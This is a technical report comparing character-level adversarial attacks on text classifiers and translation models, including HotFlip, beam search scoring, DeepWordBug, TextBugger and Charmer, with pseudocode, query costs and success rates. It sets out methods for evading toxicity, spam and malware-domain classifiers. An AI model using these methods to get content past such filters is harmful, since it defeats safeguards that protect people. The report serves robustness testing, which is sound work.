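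It isn't clear how much of this carries over to characters. A character attack chooses among about a hundred symbols, and the HotFlip classifier is far shallower than Gemma, which has 26 layers. GCG did better than a gradient-free search on features in Gemma's early layers and slightly worse on features in the last layers. This would be expected if the estimate gets worse as more layers separate the input from the target, but late-layer features may also be harder to activate for other reasons.

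Anyone testing a character-level classifier can measure how accurate the gradient's estimates are for that model by trying every single-character flip on a sample of texts and checking where the best one stood in the gradient's ranking. At the 14 seconds per text calculated earlier, a sample of 100 texts takes about 23 minutes.

### One-shot and greedy search

The simplest way to make several edits is to compute the gradient once and apply the r best flips together:

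```
ONE-SHOT(text, r)
  compute the gradient table at text
  at each position, find the flip with the highest estimate
  apply the r best of these flips, all at once
  run the model on the result
```

In the variant by Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, the attack applies the best operation to every word, so the budget is the number of words and the attack does not need to compare estimates across the text. They use this version to generate training examples quickly.

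If the first-order approximation were exact, one-shot search would be the best possible attack. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) shows that the approximation turns the effect of a set of replacements into a sum with one term per position. The attacker can then maximise each term separately and take the r largest. But ReLU units make the network less smooth than the approximation assumes, and Lei and colleagues point out that even synonyms may not have nearby vectors.

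Several edits also interact. Let g be the gradient, H the matrix of second derivatives, and v₁ and v₂ the vectors of two edits. If the network is smooth, then to second order

J(x + v₁ + v₂) ≈ J(x) + g·v₁ + g·v₂ + ½ v₁·Hv₁ + ½ v₂·Hv₂ + v₁·Hv₂

The last term is the interaction, which one-shot search ignores. If the attacker applies v₁ and then computes a new gradient, that gradient is approximately g + Hv₁. The estimate for the second edit becomes g·v₂ + v₁·Hv₂, which includes the interaction. The estimates still omit each edit's own curvature term, ½ v·Hv.

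Suppose a second flip also lowers w by 1, as flip C does. Both have an estimated gain of 0.358 on the original text, so a one-shot attack with two edits uses both, although the first already switches the unit off. If the attack recomputes the gradient after the first flip, the second has an estimated gain of zero. Several flips in the same word are probably redundant in a similar way, since one can be enough to make the word unrecognisable. Limiting the attack to one edit per word avoids this redundancy.

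Greedy search recomputes the gradient after every edit:

```
GREEDY(text, r)
  repeat r times
    run the model on text, and stop if it errs
    compute the gradient table at text
    apply the edit with the highest estimate
  run the model on text
```

This procedure never checks whether an edit raised the loss and never undoes one. If the first flip's score was an overestimate, the flip still stays in the text and uses up one of the r edits.

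### Beam search and its two scores

Beam search keeps several partly edited texts, so that one bad edit doesn't ruin the attack:

```
BEAM(text, r, b)
  beam = [text]
  repeat r times
    for each text t in beam
      run the model on t, and stop if it errs
      compute the gradient table at t
      score every single edit of t
    beam = the b edited texts with the best scores, without duplicates
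  run the model on every text in beam
```

Removing duplicates is necessary because the same flips in a different order give the same text. Five flips have 120 possible orders, so copies of one text could fill a beam of ten. Near-duplicates are a subtler problem. Cardoso and colleagues observed that selecting from one pool soon leaves only minor variations of a single prompt, so they divided their pool into groups that don't compete with each other.

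There are two ways to score the edited texts. Ebrahimi and colleagues add up the estimates along the path. Let x₀ be the original text, x₁ the text after edit c₁, and x₂ the text after c₁ and c₂. The score of three edits is then

estimate of c₁ at x₀ + estimate of c₂ at x₁ + estimate of c₃ at x₂

Each estimate comes from a fresh gradient, but an error in an early one stays in the total for the rest of the search. The score of Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou uses the true loss of the text reached so far and estimates only the next edit:

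J(x₂) + estimate of c₃ at x₂

This takes no additional passes, because the forward pass that precedes the gradient computation already gives J(x₂).

Suppose the beam holds one text with flip B and another with flip C, and that adding flip D lowers s by 1 in either text. After B, s is 1 and the slope of the loss is 0.269. After C, s is 1.7 and the slope is 0.154.

| Edits | Sum of estimates | True loss so far plus next estimate | True loss after both edits |
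|---|---|---|---|
| B, then D | 0.119 + 0.269 = 0.388 | 0.313 + 0.269 = 0.582 | 0.693 |
| C, then D | 0.358 + 0.154 = 0.512 | 0.168 + 0.154 = 0.322 | 0.403 |

The sum of estimates ranks the path through C first, even though that path's first edit did almost nothing. The other score correctly ranks the path through B first. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou report that their score performed better than the sum, but they give no figures. Their score also requires no extra computation, so there is little reason to use the older one.

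With either score, the attack discards flip A before running the model on it. In the first step, all candidates start from the same text and therefore have the same true loss, so both scores rank them by the estimate alone, and A's estimate is zero.

### Running the model on a shortlist

A more expensive remedy is to use the gradient only for a shortlist and let the model decide among the flips on it. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, call their version HotFlip+. They attacked a classifier of toxic comments and wanted its toxicity score to go down:

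```
HOTFLIP+(text)
  beam = [text]
  repeat
    if the least toxic text in beam scores below 0.5, return it
    start a new beam
    for each text t in beam
      estimate every flip of t from its gradient
      for each flip with a higher estimate than the lowest on the beam
        run the model on the flipped text
        keep the text if it is among the 3 least toxic so far
    beam = new beam
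```

Gil and colleagues introduced the forward passes because the flip with the highest gradient estimate may not be the best. HotFlip+ needed fewer flips than ordinary HotFlip but was much slower. The number of forward passes is hard to predict because the length of the shortlist depends on the estimates already on the beam. Fixing the shortlist at k flips makes this number easier to predict.

GCG samples candidates from the tokens with the best estimates, computes the true loss for each, and keeps the best. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a GCG variant that replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one. The prediction doesn't need to be exact, because the variant still uses the true loss to make the final choice.

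Even a shortlist can leave out the best edits. Flip A has an estimate of zero, so it ranks behind every flip with a positive estimate, and a 200-character text may have thousands of those. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) partly solves this in an attack that plants a passage for a search system to return. The attack makes a separate shortlist for each position, so that a few positions with large gradients can't fill the list. If no candidate lowers the attacker's loss, the passage stays unchanged, and the next round tries the second tier of candidates.

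Lei and colleagues measured how much it helps to check the model's actual output when an attack replaces words with paraphrases. Their method uses the length of the gradient vector to choose five words, tries combinations of replacements for them, and keeps the combination whose actual output is best for the attack. They compared it with a method that uses only the gradient and with a greedy search that uses only the model's outputs. All three methods could change up to 20% of the words, and the target was a word-level convolutional network.

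| Dataset | Gradient alone | Outputs alone | Gradient, then outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Spam | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The combined method was also three to five times faster than the search with outputs alone. Part of its lead over that search may come from the 5% dropout that Lei and colleagues left on during the attack, which is unusual. Dropout randomly switches off units and makes the output noisy, so the effect of replacing one word is harder to detect than that of replacing five. Dropout is less likely to explain the poor results of the gradient alone, because that method doesn't compare noisy outputs. But paraphrases are a hard case for the gradient method, since the attacker has at most 15 replacements per word and can't choose whichever vector lies furthest along the gradient.

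Some implementations of "HotFlip" run none of these character searches. The HotFlip recipe in TextAttack, an open-source library, combines beam search with gradient-based replacement of whole words. The version in OpenAttack, another library, also replaces words, and its listed requirements are the victim's predictions and probabilities, not gradients. A report that a model withstood "HotFlip" is therefore hard to interpret without the name and settings of the implementation.

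### What each search costs

The table gives the number of passes for one text with L = 200 characters, an alphabet of |V| = 70, a beam width of b = 10, a budget of r = 5 and a shortlist of k = 100. "Exact" means the attacker runs the model on every possible flip instead of using gradients. The formulas for beam search slightly overstate the number of passes, because the first step starts from only one text.

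| Search | Forward passes | Backward passes | Forward, in the example | Backward, in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Greedy | r + 1 | r | 6 | 5 |
| Beam | br | br | 50 | 50 |
| Beam with shortlist | br(1 + k) | br | 5,050 | 50 |
| Exact greedy | rL\|V\| | none | 70,000 | none |
| Exact beam | brL\|V\| | none | 700,000 | none |

At a thousand forward passes per second, exact beam search takes almost 12 minutes per text. Gradient-based beam search takes about 0.15 seconds if a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes. The shortlist increases this to about five seconds, which is still practical for a test on a few thousand texts. With the 10% budget of Ebrahimi and colleagues, r is 20 for a text of this length, and every version of beam search takes four times as long.

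Pass counts leave out the work of scoring and sorting the edits. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou compared greedy gradient search with random edits in one of their translation attacks, which tried to remove a chosen word from the output. The random attacker needed roughly four to five times as many queries, but both attacks took about the same time because the gradient attack also ran backward passes and sorted the derivatives. Part of that overhead is avoidable, since a search that needs only the ten best scores doesn't have to sort all 14,000.

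### When greedy search has a guarantee

Lei and colleagues prove that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard in general, so probably no algorithm can do it efficiently for every classifier. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly W. Each word in a text stands for one number and has a single possible replacement worth zero, so replacing a word removes its number from the sum. The attacker's goal is to get the sum as close to W as possible. An attack that always found the best set of replacements would therefore also solve the subset-sum problem.

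This result concerns edit budgets that grow with the length of the text. For a fixed budget of r flips, trying every combination takes at most about (L|V|)^r passes, which is polynomial in L, but with three flips the search would still take the 14 years calculated earlier.

Greedy search comes with a guarantee if edits have diminishing returns. Let f(S) be the best result the attacker can get by changing only the positions in the set S. The function f is submodular if adding a position i to a small set S helps at least as much as adding it to any larger set T that contains S:

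f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T)

Suppose the best set of r positions is better than the current set by G. With diminishing returns, at least one position in the best set would improve the current set by G/r or more if added now. Greedy search adds the position with the largest gain, so the gap shrinks to at most (1 − 1/r)G. After r steps, at most (1 − 1/r)^r of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%. Greedy search therefore achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible improvement.

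The argument assumes that the attacker finds the largest true gain at every step. If the estimates instead lead the attacker to a position with only a fraction α of that gain at each step, the same calculation guarantees a share of 1 − e^−α. In the toy example, the estimates favour flip C, whose true gain is 12% of A's. With α = 0.12 at every step, the guarantee falls from 63% to 11%.

The greedy attack above also differs from the theory in that it leaves earlier flips as they are, whereas computing f for a larger set means reconsidering the replacements at every position already in the set.

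Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two kinds of classifier. The first is a word-level convolutional network without a softmax, with non-overlapping windows and non-negative output weights. This result also requires the attacker to use only replacements that don't lower any filter's response. The second is a recurrent network whose hidden state is a single number, with positive weights and an activation function that rises more and more slowly. Neither result applies to the HotFlip classifier, because it has overlapping windows and much larger recurrent layers.

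Real networks can easily violate diminishing returns. Suppose two flips each raise u by 0.4 in the earlier ReLU unit, where u = −0.5. Either flip alone leaves the unit off and s unchanged, but together they raise u to 0.3 and lower s by 0.9. A greedy search would choose any flip that lowers s by 0.1 over either of these, even if it scored every candidate by its true loss.

The loss itself can have increasing returns. In the additive toy classifier, four flips that each lower s by 1 raise the loss by 0.186, 0.380, 0.620 and 0.814 in turn. Such a loss is not submodular, so the guarantee for greedy search doesn't apply, but the search may still work well. In this example it finds the best flips because their ranking never changes.

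### When to stop

Most attacks stop at the first text that the model misclassifies, which keeps the number of edits low. An attacker can instead keep editing until the model is confident in the wrong category. Ebrahimi and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the wrong category at least a chosen level of confidence, and varied that level. Beam search was more effective than greedy search, especially when the required confidence was high. Lei and colleagues stopped their attack when the target category reached a probability of 0.7.

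HotFlip+ stops once the probability of "toxic" falls below 0.5. When Gil and colleagues generated examples for training another network to imitate the attack, they continued until the probability of the correct label fell below 0.15. A lower limit requires more edits and makes success rarer within the same budget, so success rates measured with different limits aren't comparable.

A probability below 0.5 for the correct category means the model has made an error when there are two categories, but not necessarily when there are four, as in AG's News. If the correct category is World and it has a probability of 0.4, while the other three have 0.2 each, the classifier still predicts World. A stopping rule that only checks whether the correct category is below 0.5 would wrongly count this as a success. The rule should compare the correct category's probability with the highest of the others.

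The attack also has to run the model on the texts left in the beam after the last edit. Before this run, their scores include an estimate for the final flip, so the highest-scoring text may still be classified correctly while the seventh-ranked one is misclassified.

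## How query-based attacks search without gradients

An attacker who can't compute gradients can still submit edited texts and watch the classifier's output. Each query takes one forward pass and gives the true effect of one edit, while a gradient gives estimates for all edits at once. Flip A in the toy example above has an estimated gain of zero, but a query shows that it lowers the classifier's confidence. A 200-character text has about 28,000 possible single edits, so the attacker has to choose which ones to test.

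### Random changes

The cheapest method is to change characters at random. Belinkov and Bisk used an attack called Key, which replaces a character with one of its neighbours on the keyboard. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared HotFlip with a stronger version, Key*, which can use any character in the alphabet. In its simplest form it works like this:

```
KEY*(text, r)
  repeat r times
    replace a random character with a random one from the alphabet
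    run the model on text, and stop if it errs
```

Ebrahimi and colleagues call their random attacker greedy, which suggests that it keeps only helpful changes, but they don't give the selection rule or the number of changes it tries per step. This makes the baseline hard to interpret, because an attacker that makes 20 blind changes is much weaker than one that draws 1,000 random changes at each step and keeps the best.

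Random search can work using only the predicted label. Suppose 14 of the 13,800 single flips of a text change the prediction. An attacker who draws flips at random without repeating any needs 920 queries on average to find one of the 14.

### Ranking words and then adding typos

DeepWordBug, the attack of Gao and colleagues, uses its queries to find the important tokens and then edits those tokens blindly. A token is a word if the target is a word-level model and a character if it is a character-level model. The simplest of its four scores, Replace-1, measures how much the model's confidence F falls when the attacker replaces token i with an unknown one:

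Replace-1(i) = F(x₁ … xₙ) − F(x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, unknown, xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ)

Gao and colleagues start from the same first-order approximation as HotFlip. Because they can't compute the derivative, they measure the change in the classifier's output instead. The measurement is exact, but it covers only one replacement per position, and that replacement isn't the typo the attacker eventually uses.

The other scores suit recurrent networks, which read a text in order. The head score is the change in confidence when token i joins the tokens before it, and the tail score is the change when it joins the tokens after it:

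head(i) = F(x₁ … xᵢ) − F(x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

tail(i) = F(xᵢ … xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ)

The combined score is head(i) + λ · tail(i), where the attacker chooses the weight λ. Gao and colleagues point out that a recurrent network can produce all the head scores in a single forward pass, but the attacker needs access to its intermediate outputs to use them. If a remote service returns only a final answer, the attacker must query it separately for every prefix. Against their character-level convolutional network, Replace-1 was the most effective of the four scores on seven of eight datasets, so it is the natural choice for such a model.

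```
DEEPWORDBUG(text, r)
  query the model to score every token
  sort the tokens by score, highest first
  while the edit distance used is below r
    put a random typo into the next token on the list
  return text
```

Each typo is a swap, a substitution, a deletion or an insertion. The loop never runs the model, so the attack uses its whole edit budget even when the first typo would have been enough. The attacker then needs one more query to find out whether the attack worked. Because the ranking is based only on the unedited text, the attack can also waste several edits on one word when the target is a character-level model, as one-shot gradient search can.

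Choosing typos at random weakens an attack on a word-level model only slightly, because nearly every misspelling becomes the same "unknown" symbol. Gao and colleagues found only small differences between the four kinds of typo on such a model. Swaps did somewhat worse because each uses two units of edit distance. In a character-level model, every misspelling is a different input, so a random letter may be much less effective than the best one.

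The black-box attack by Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, tests several typos before choosing one. It also avoids scoring every word in a long document:

```
TEXTBUGGER(text)
  run the model on each sentence by itself
  drop sentences whose label differs from that of the whole text
  for each remaining sentence, most confident first
    score each word by the fall in confidence when it is removed
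    for each word, highest score first
      make five altered versions of the word and run the model on each
      keep the version that lowers the confidence most
      give up if the text is no longer similar enough to the original
      stop if the model errs
```

The five versions come from inserting a space, deleting an inner letter, swapping two inner letters, replacing a character with a lookalike or keyboard neighbour ("0" for "o"), and replacing the whole word with one of similar meaning. Whole-word replacement isn't a character edit, so anyone testing robustness to typos should turn it off. Li and colleagues insert spaces only in words of fewer than six letters, since longer words might split into two real ones, but their example "f oolish" breaks this rule because "foolish" has seven letters. The similarity check compares sentence vectors from a separate model, which the attacker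 can run without querying the target.

Suppose an attacker has to alter five words in a 200-character text with two sentences and 35 words. TextBugger takes at most 1 + 2 + 35 + 5 × 5 = 63 queries. DeepWordBug takes 37 if it ranks the words and 202 if it ranks the characters. Both DeepWordBug counts include one query on the original text and one on the result.

The ranking of attacks by running time can reverse on long documents. On film reviews averaging 216 words, Li and colleagues took 33 seconds per review to attack Google's sentiment service with TextBugger and 267 seconds with DeepWordBug. DeepWordBug scores every word in the review before making an edit, while TextBugger can succeed in the first sentence without scoring the rest.

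### Trying every allowed edit

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) skip the ranking and try every edit in a restricted set. The attacker may swap two adjacent inner letters, delete an inner letter, replace one with a keyboard neighbour, or insert a letter inside a word. The first and last letters stay fixed, and the attacker may not edit common function words or words of fewer than four letters. Pruthi and colleagues base these rules on psychological studies that found people can still read words with jumbled inner letters.

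```
TRY-ALL(text, r)
  repeat r times
    for each allowed edit in a word not yet edited
      run the model on the edited text, and stop if it errs
    text = the edited text with the lowest confidence
```

A seven-letter word allows 4 swaps, 5 deletions and 6 × 26 = 156 insertions. If each inner letter has about five neighbours on the keyboard, substitutions add about 25, for a total of about 190. In a text with 18 such words, choosing the first edit takes up to 3,420 queries and choosing the second takes up to 3,230. Trying every pair of edits in different words would take about 5.5 million queries.

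If this search finds no successful single edit, then no allowed single edit changes the prediction. With two or more edits, it can miss a successful combination because it keeps only the best first edit. The accuracy it measures is then an upper limit on the model's true accuracy under attack.

Both results apply only to the allowed edits. Neither of the HotFlip examples at the start of this report is an allowed edit, because "mooP" changes the last letter and the B in "oBposition" isn't a keyboard neighbour of p.

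### Charmer

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, remove these restrictions and reduce the cost by preselecting positions. Their attack, Charmer, begins by putting a blank symbol before, between and after all the characters. With a dot for the blank, "cat" becomes ·c·a·t· and a text S of |S| characters becomes a row of 2|S| + 1 positions. The attacker replaces the symbol at one position and then removes all the blanks:

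| Replacement in ·c·a·t· | Resulting text | Kind of edit |
|---|---|---|
| a becomes h | cht | substitution |
| the blank before a becomes h | chat | insertion |
| a becomes a blank | ct | deletion |

Every text at edit distance 1 from the original is one such replacement away, so a single loop over positions and symbols covers all three operations. The loop produces some texts more than once. For example, deleting either l from "Hello" gives "Helo". No blanks reach the model, so it needs no special training, unlike in the method of Guo and colleagues. The attacker also doesn't need to sum over shifted letters as in HotFlip, because each query runs the model on the edited text.

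A 200-character text has 401 positions, and with an alphabet of 70, each position can hold 71 symbols, including the blank. Trying them all would take 401 × 71 = 28,471 forward passes per edit. (Of these, 401 leave the text unchanged, because they put back the symbol that was already there.) Charmer first tests each position with one character, a space, and tries the full alphabet only at the n most promising positions:

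```
CHARMER(text, r, n)
  repeat r times
    put blanks before, between and after all characters
    for each of the 2|S| + 1 positions
      put a space there, or a blank if it already holds a space
      remove the blanks, run the model and record the loss
    select the n positions with the highest loss
    for each selected position and each symbol, including the blank
      make the replacement, remove the blanks and run the model
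    text = the edited text with the highest loss
    stop if the model errs on text
```

With n = 20, one edit takes 401 + 20 × 71 = 1,821 forward passes, about a sixteenth of the full search. Charmer repeats the ranking after each edit, so it accounts for interactions that DeepWordBug and TextBugger miss.

The loss is the highest score among the wrong categories minus the score of the correct one, so it is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the text. This avoids the flat part of the log-loss, and it is more reliable than checking only whether the correct category's probability is below 0.5. If a service returns probabilities instead of raw scores, the attacker can get the same number by subtracting their logarithms.

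Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose n by trying values from 1 to 70 in one-edit attacks on a BERT classifier of film-review sentences. The success rate kept rising with n, but slowly above 20. At every n, the space test found much better positions than random selection and added only about 0.25 seconds. The sentences averaged 214 positions, but the paper's news texts have up to 1,689 (844 characters), so the best n may be higher for them.

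The space test can also miss useful positions next to an existing space. Inserting another space there only produces a double space, which some models ignore, but inserting a letter at the start or end of the word might have worked well. A text of 35 words has 68 such positions.

The search also stalls when no replacement at the selected positions raises the loss. The unchanged text is among the candidates, so the search keeps it and repeats the same queries in the next round. An implementation should detect this and either stop or try the next n positions.

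The number of passes also depends on the size of the alphabet, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues build from the characters in each dataset. The alphabet has 55 characters for the film reviews but 233 for a question-answering dataset that includes Chinese characters and phonetic symbols. For that second dataset, the 20 positions alone require 4,680 passes per edit.

Charmer-Fast tries the alphabet at only the best position (n = 1), which reduces the passes per edit for the 200-character text to 472, most of them now used to rank positions. Because Llama 2 takes much more compute to run, Abad Rocamora and colleagues attack it by first masking one token at a time, then testing positions only inside the tokens that matter most.

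### Comparing the costs

The table gives the number of forward passes each attack needs to make five edits to the same 200-character text, assuming none stops early. The counts don't account for the slight growth of the text after an insertion.

| Attack | Forward passes | Output needed |
|---|---|---|
| Key*, one random change per step | 5 | label |
| TextBugger | up to 63 | confidence |
| DeepWordBug, ranking characters | 202 | confidence |
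| Charmer-Fast | 2,360 | class scores |
| Charmer, n = 20 | 9,105 | class scores |
| Pruthi and colleagues | about 15,200 | label for one edit, confidence for more |
| Every single edit at each step | 142,355 | class scores |

For five edits, greedy gradient search needs six forward and five backward passes, and beam search with a width of ten needs 50 of each. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, Charmer uses about 570 times as much computation as the greedy search and 60 times as much as the beam search.

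The difference in waiting time can be much smaller. The 401 test queries don't depend on each other, so the attacker can run them as one batch, then run the 1,420 candidates as another. Successive edits can't share a batch, because each starts from the text the last one produced. Five edits with Charmer therefore take ten rounds, while greedy gradient search takes five rounds and a final check. On hardware that can process a whole batch at once, Charmer might take only a few times as long as greedy gradient search for one text.

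This advantage mostly disappears in a test on thousands of texts, because the gradient attacker can fill each batch with different texts. The total number of passes then determines the time. At a thousand passes per second, Charmer takes about nine seconds per text, and greedy gradient search takes 0.016 seconds.

Charmer uses the extra passes to measure true losses, so it won't select an overestimated edit like flip C. Like any greedy search, though, it can miss edits that work only in combination.

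### When queries are scarce

A model's owner can query it without limit, but outsiders often face quotas or fees. Li and colleagues note that online text services limit free use. Pruthi and colleagues describe their measurements as worst-case because a real attacker may get only a few queries. With 100 queries per text, an attacker can rank words with DeepWordBug or TextBugger but can't finish Charmer's first ranking. With 1,000, Charmer-Fast can make two edits.

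Most of these methods stop working if the service returns only a label, because removing a word usually leaves the label unchanged and nearly every word gets the same score. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who may see only the prediction, but TextBugger uses the classifier's confidence to rank words and to choose among the altered versions. An attacker who sees only labels can still make random changes or try every allowed single edit.

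The alternative is to prepare the edits on a substitute model, as Liang and colleagues suggested. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, a survey (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), describes this as the usual black-box method.

Li and colleagues compared transferred attacks with attacks that query the target directly. They used gradients to attack three film-review classifiers of their own, then submitted the resulting texts to five other sentiment classifiers, four of them online services. Between 14.5% and 31.4% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the pair of models, compared with 70% to 100% when they queried the same five targets directly. Transfer is therefore a poor way to measure a classifier's robustness, but it may be enough for a spammer who can send many different messages and needs only some of them to get through.

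## Success rate and speed on character-level models

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on 760 texts, 10% of the AG's News test set. The CharCNN-LSTM classifies about 700 of them correctly before any attack. They used a beam search of width ten with flips, insertions and deletions. It could edit up to 10% of a text's characters but only one character per word, a limit they added to speed up the search.

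The attack succeeded on more than 90% of the texts even when the classifier had to give the wrong category a probability of at least 0.9. With 700 texts, the sampling error is about two percentage points either way, so the small sample is not a serious problem. When the required probability was 0.5, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. That is about eight edits in a text of 200 characters, less than half the number allowed.

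In a longer 2017 version of the paper, raising the confidence in the wrong label required for success from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the average share of edited characters from 4.1% to 5.28%. Only 30% of the successful attacks in that version needed just one or two edits, so the "mooP" example was easier than most. Scoring the beam search by the sum of estimates or by the true loss plus the next estimate made almost no difference to the success rate.

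About 80% of the edits were flips, and deletions outnumbered insertions by two to one. This is odd, because there are many more possible insertions than deletions, and insertions had succeeded slightly more often when Ebrahimi tested each alone. The division by √(2N) may be part of the reason, since a deletion normally changes one fewer slot than an insertion at the same place.

When Ebrahimi and colleagues made as many random changes as HotFlip had made, they fooled the classifier on only 2.7% of texts at 0.5 confidence. A beam search with random numbers in place of the gradient reached 6.2%. The second test is more informative because it keeps the beam search and removes only the gradient's contribution, and it shows that the gradient accounts for nearly all of the attack's success. But the random search covers only about ten edited texts per step and doesn't use their losses to choose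 among them, so we can't infer much from it about how HotFlip compares with a good query-based attack.

### How one letter moves a word

In the CharCNN-LSTM, an edit inside a word can affect the prediction only through that word's vector. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that HotFlip's edits moved this vector much further than random edits did, both after the convolution and after the highway layer. This helps explain why random edits failed so often.

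The nearest neighbours of the edited words show where the vectors ended up:

| Original | Edited | Nearest words to the edited form |
|---|---|---|
| you | yoTu | Tutu, Hutu, Turku, Futurum |
| Alps | llps | lips, laps, legs, slips |
| talk | taln | tall, tale, tales, talent |
| past | pas!t | pasturing, pasture, pastor, Task |
| actor | actr | act, acting, actress, acts |

Most of the neighbours share a run of letters with the misspelling, such as "tal" or "act", as one would expect from filters that detect short strings. An edit breaks up strings that activate some filters and creates strings that activate others.

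The word "you" gives almost no evidence of a text's topic, but its misspelling lies close to the names of an archbishop, an African people and a Finnish city, which would all fit a World story. So an edit can add false evidence for a category as well as remove true evidence. "Actr" stays among words about acting, and that move alone seems unlikely to change a category. The table shows that an edit can move a word a long way, but it doesn't show which of these edits changed a prediction.

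### Do gradients beat queries?

In *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024) studied character-level classifiers that detect domain names generated by malware. They concentrated on white-box attacks because they considered it well known that gradient-based ones "should always be stronger than black-box attacks".

An attacker with access to a model's parameters can also run every query-based attack on it, so the best attack with that access is at least as strong as the best one without it. But a particular gradient-based attack won't necessarily beat one that doesn't use gradients. Of the 32 white-box attacks that Drichel and colleagues built, 19 got nearly every malicious domain past an unhardened classifier, while the other 13 were less effective despite full access. Lei and colleagues say gradient methods for text are efficient but have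 a poor success rate, though their own evidence comes from replacing words with paraphrases.

The most direct test on a character-level model is a small timing experiment in the 2017 version of the HotFlip paper. Ebrahimi and colleagues ran two beam searches on 100 sentences, which averaged 44 characters and used an alphabet of 80. One search used gradients and a beam width of ten. The other used a beam width of five and ran the model on every possible change at each step. The second search needs no gradients, so it is a query-based attack, though it requires a very large number of queries. Both searches fooled the model on all 100 sentences.

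| | 1 edit | 2 edits | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, true losses | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| Sentences, gradient | 34% | 29% | 37% |
| Seconds per sentence, true losses | 10.3 | 70.2 | 705 |
| Seconds per sentence, gradient | 0.11 | 0.93 | 2.7 |

The search with true losses needed about one edit fewer on average than the gradient search, but it took 111 seconds per sentence instead of 1.3, about 85 times as long. It is the better choice when edits are limited but queries and time are not.

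The first column also measures how well the gradient ranks single edits. A single edit was enough for 59 sentences, but the gradient search found a successful one for only 34 of them. For the other 25, the gradient ranking left every successful edit out of the beam.

The gap in running time depends partly on the implementation. For a sentence of 44 characters, the first step takes about 3,500 forward passes with true losses. With gradients, it takes one forward and one backward pass, plus up to ten forward passes to check the beam. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, the true-loss search needs about 270 times as much computation for this step, but the measured times differ by a factor of only 94. Either the gradient search spent much of its time outside the model, or the true-loss search processed many texts at once. A current GPU can process 3,500 short texts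 in a few batches, so anyone testing a classifier of short texts should consider computing the true losses for at least the first edit.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, tested a much cheaper query-based attack. Their target was a character-level convolutional network of Zhang and colleagues' design, trained on AG's News, with an accuracy of 90.09%. Greedy Attack masks each character in turn and selects the k positions where masking does the most damage. It then goes through these positions, tries the whole alphabet at each and keeps the most damaging character. Charmer also has these two stages, but it repeats both after every edit. For a text of L characters, Greedy Attack takes

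L + k · |V|

forward passes. The texts averaged about 279 characters and the alphabet had 69, so five edits take about 624 passes.

After the attack made five edits, changing less than 2% of the characters, the network did no better than random guessing among the four categories. It kept its original prediction for only about a quarter of the texts. Greedy Attack outperformed every other method compared, including three that used gradients. The second-best method simply masked the most important characters.

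But all three gradient methods were weaker than HotFlip. One selected positions by the length of the gradient vector and masked them. Another selected positions at random and used the signs of the gradient to choose the replacements. The third combined these two steps. None of them compared the estimated gains of all flips across the text or used a beam search. Yang and colleagues therefore showed that a good query-based attack beats crude gradient attacks. The HotFlip experiment also used a weak baseline, showing that a good gradient attack beats random edits.

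The results for HotFlip and Greedy Attack aren't directly comparable, because the target models differed and Yang and colleagues counted every change of prediction by Greedy Attack as a success, even on texts that the network had misclassified from the start. HotFlip succeeded on more than 90% of its texts, and at 0.5 confidence it changed about 4% of the characters, or 12 edits in a text of 279 characters. Greedy Attack changed the prediction on about 75% of its texts with five edits. The two attacks need similar amounts of computation, since a 12-step beam search for HotFlip takes about 120 forward and 120 backward passes, the equivalent of 360 forward passes.

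No published experiment appears to compare HotFlip with a query-efficient attack on the same character-level classifier, using the same texts and the same budget. The evidence so far supports the claim that using gradients takes much less computation than testing every edit, but not that it gives a higher success rate than well-chosen queries.

A failed gradient attack is also weak evidence that a text is safe. In *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020), HotFlip left a hardened character-level classifier's accuracy at 87.4%, while checking every allowed edit lowered it to 85.5%. Such checks are possible only when a few edits are allowed. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) describes them as unscalable on AG's News for three or more edits.

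### Random edits against a translator

Random edits do much better against translation systems. When Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou changed every word once, random edits did nearly as much damage as edits chosen by gradient, and random swaps did slightly more damage than gradient-chosen swaps for German and Czech.

Attacks on translation systems tend to need fewer edits than attacks on classifiers, because a translation can get worse in many ways, while an attack on a classifier succeeds only if it changes the predicted category. In the 2017 HotFlip experiments, 60% of the successful attacks on a translation system needed only one edit, while only 30% of those on the classifier needed one or two.

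Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou argue that general damage is the wrong test for such a brittle system, and they set the attacks two harder goals. In the controlled attack, the aim is to remove one chosen word from the translation and leave the rest alone. Let T be the original translation, T_p the same translation with the chosen word replaced by an unknown symbol, and T_adv the translation of the edited text. The attack succeeds if

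BLEU(T, T_adv) / BLEU(T, T_p) ≥ α

A high α rules out attacks that remove the word by turning the whole sentence into gibberish. Both attackers worked greedily and could edit up to 20% of the characters. The gradient attack succeeded considerably more often. Counting only the attacks that removed the word, whatever happened to the rest of the sentence, these were the average numbers of edits:

| Source language | Gradient | Random |
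|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 |

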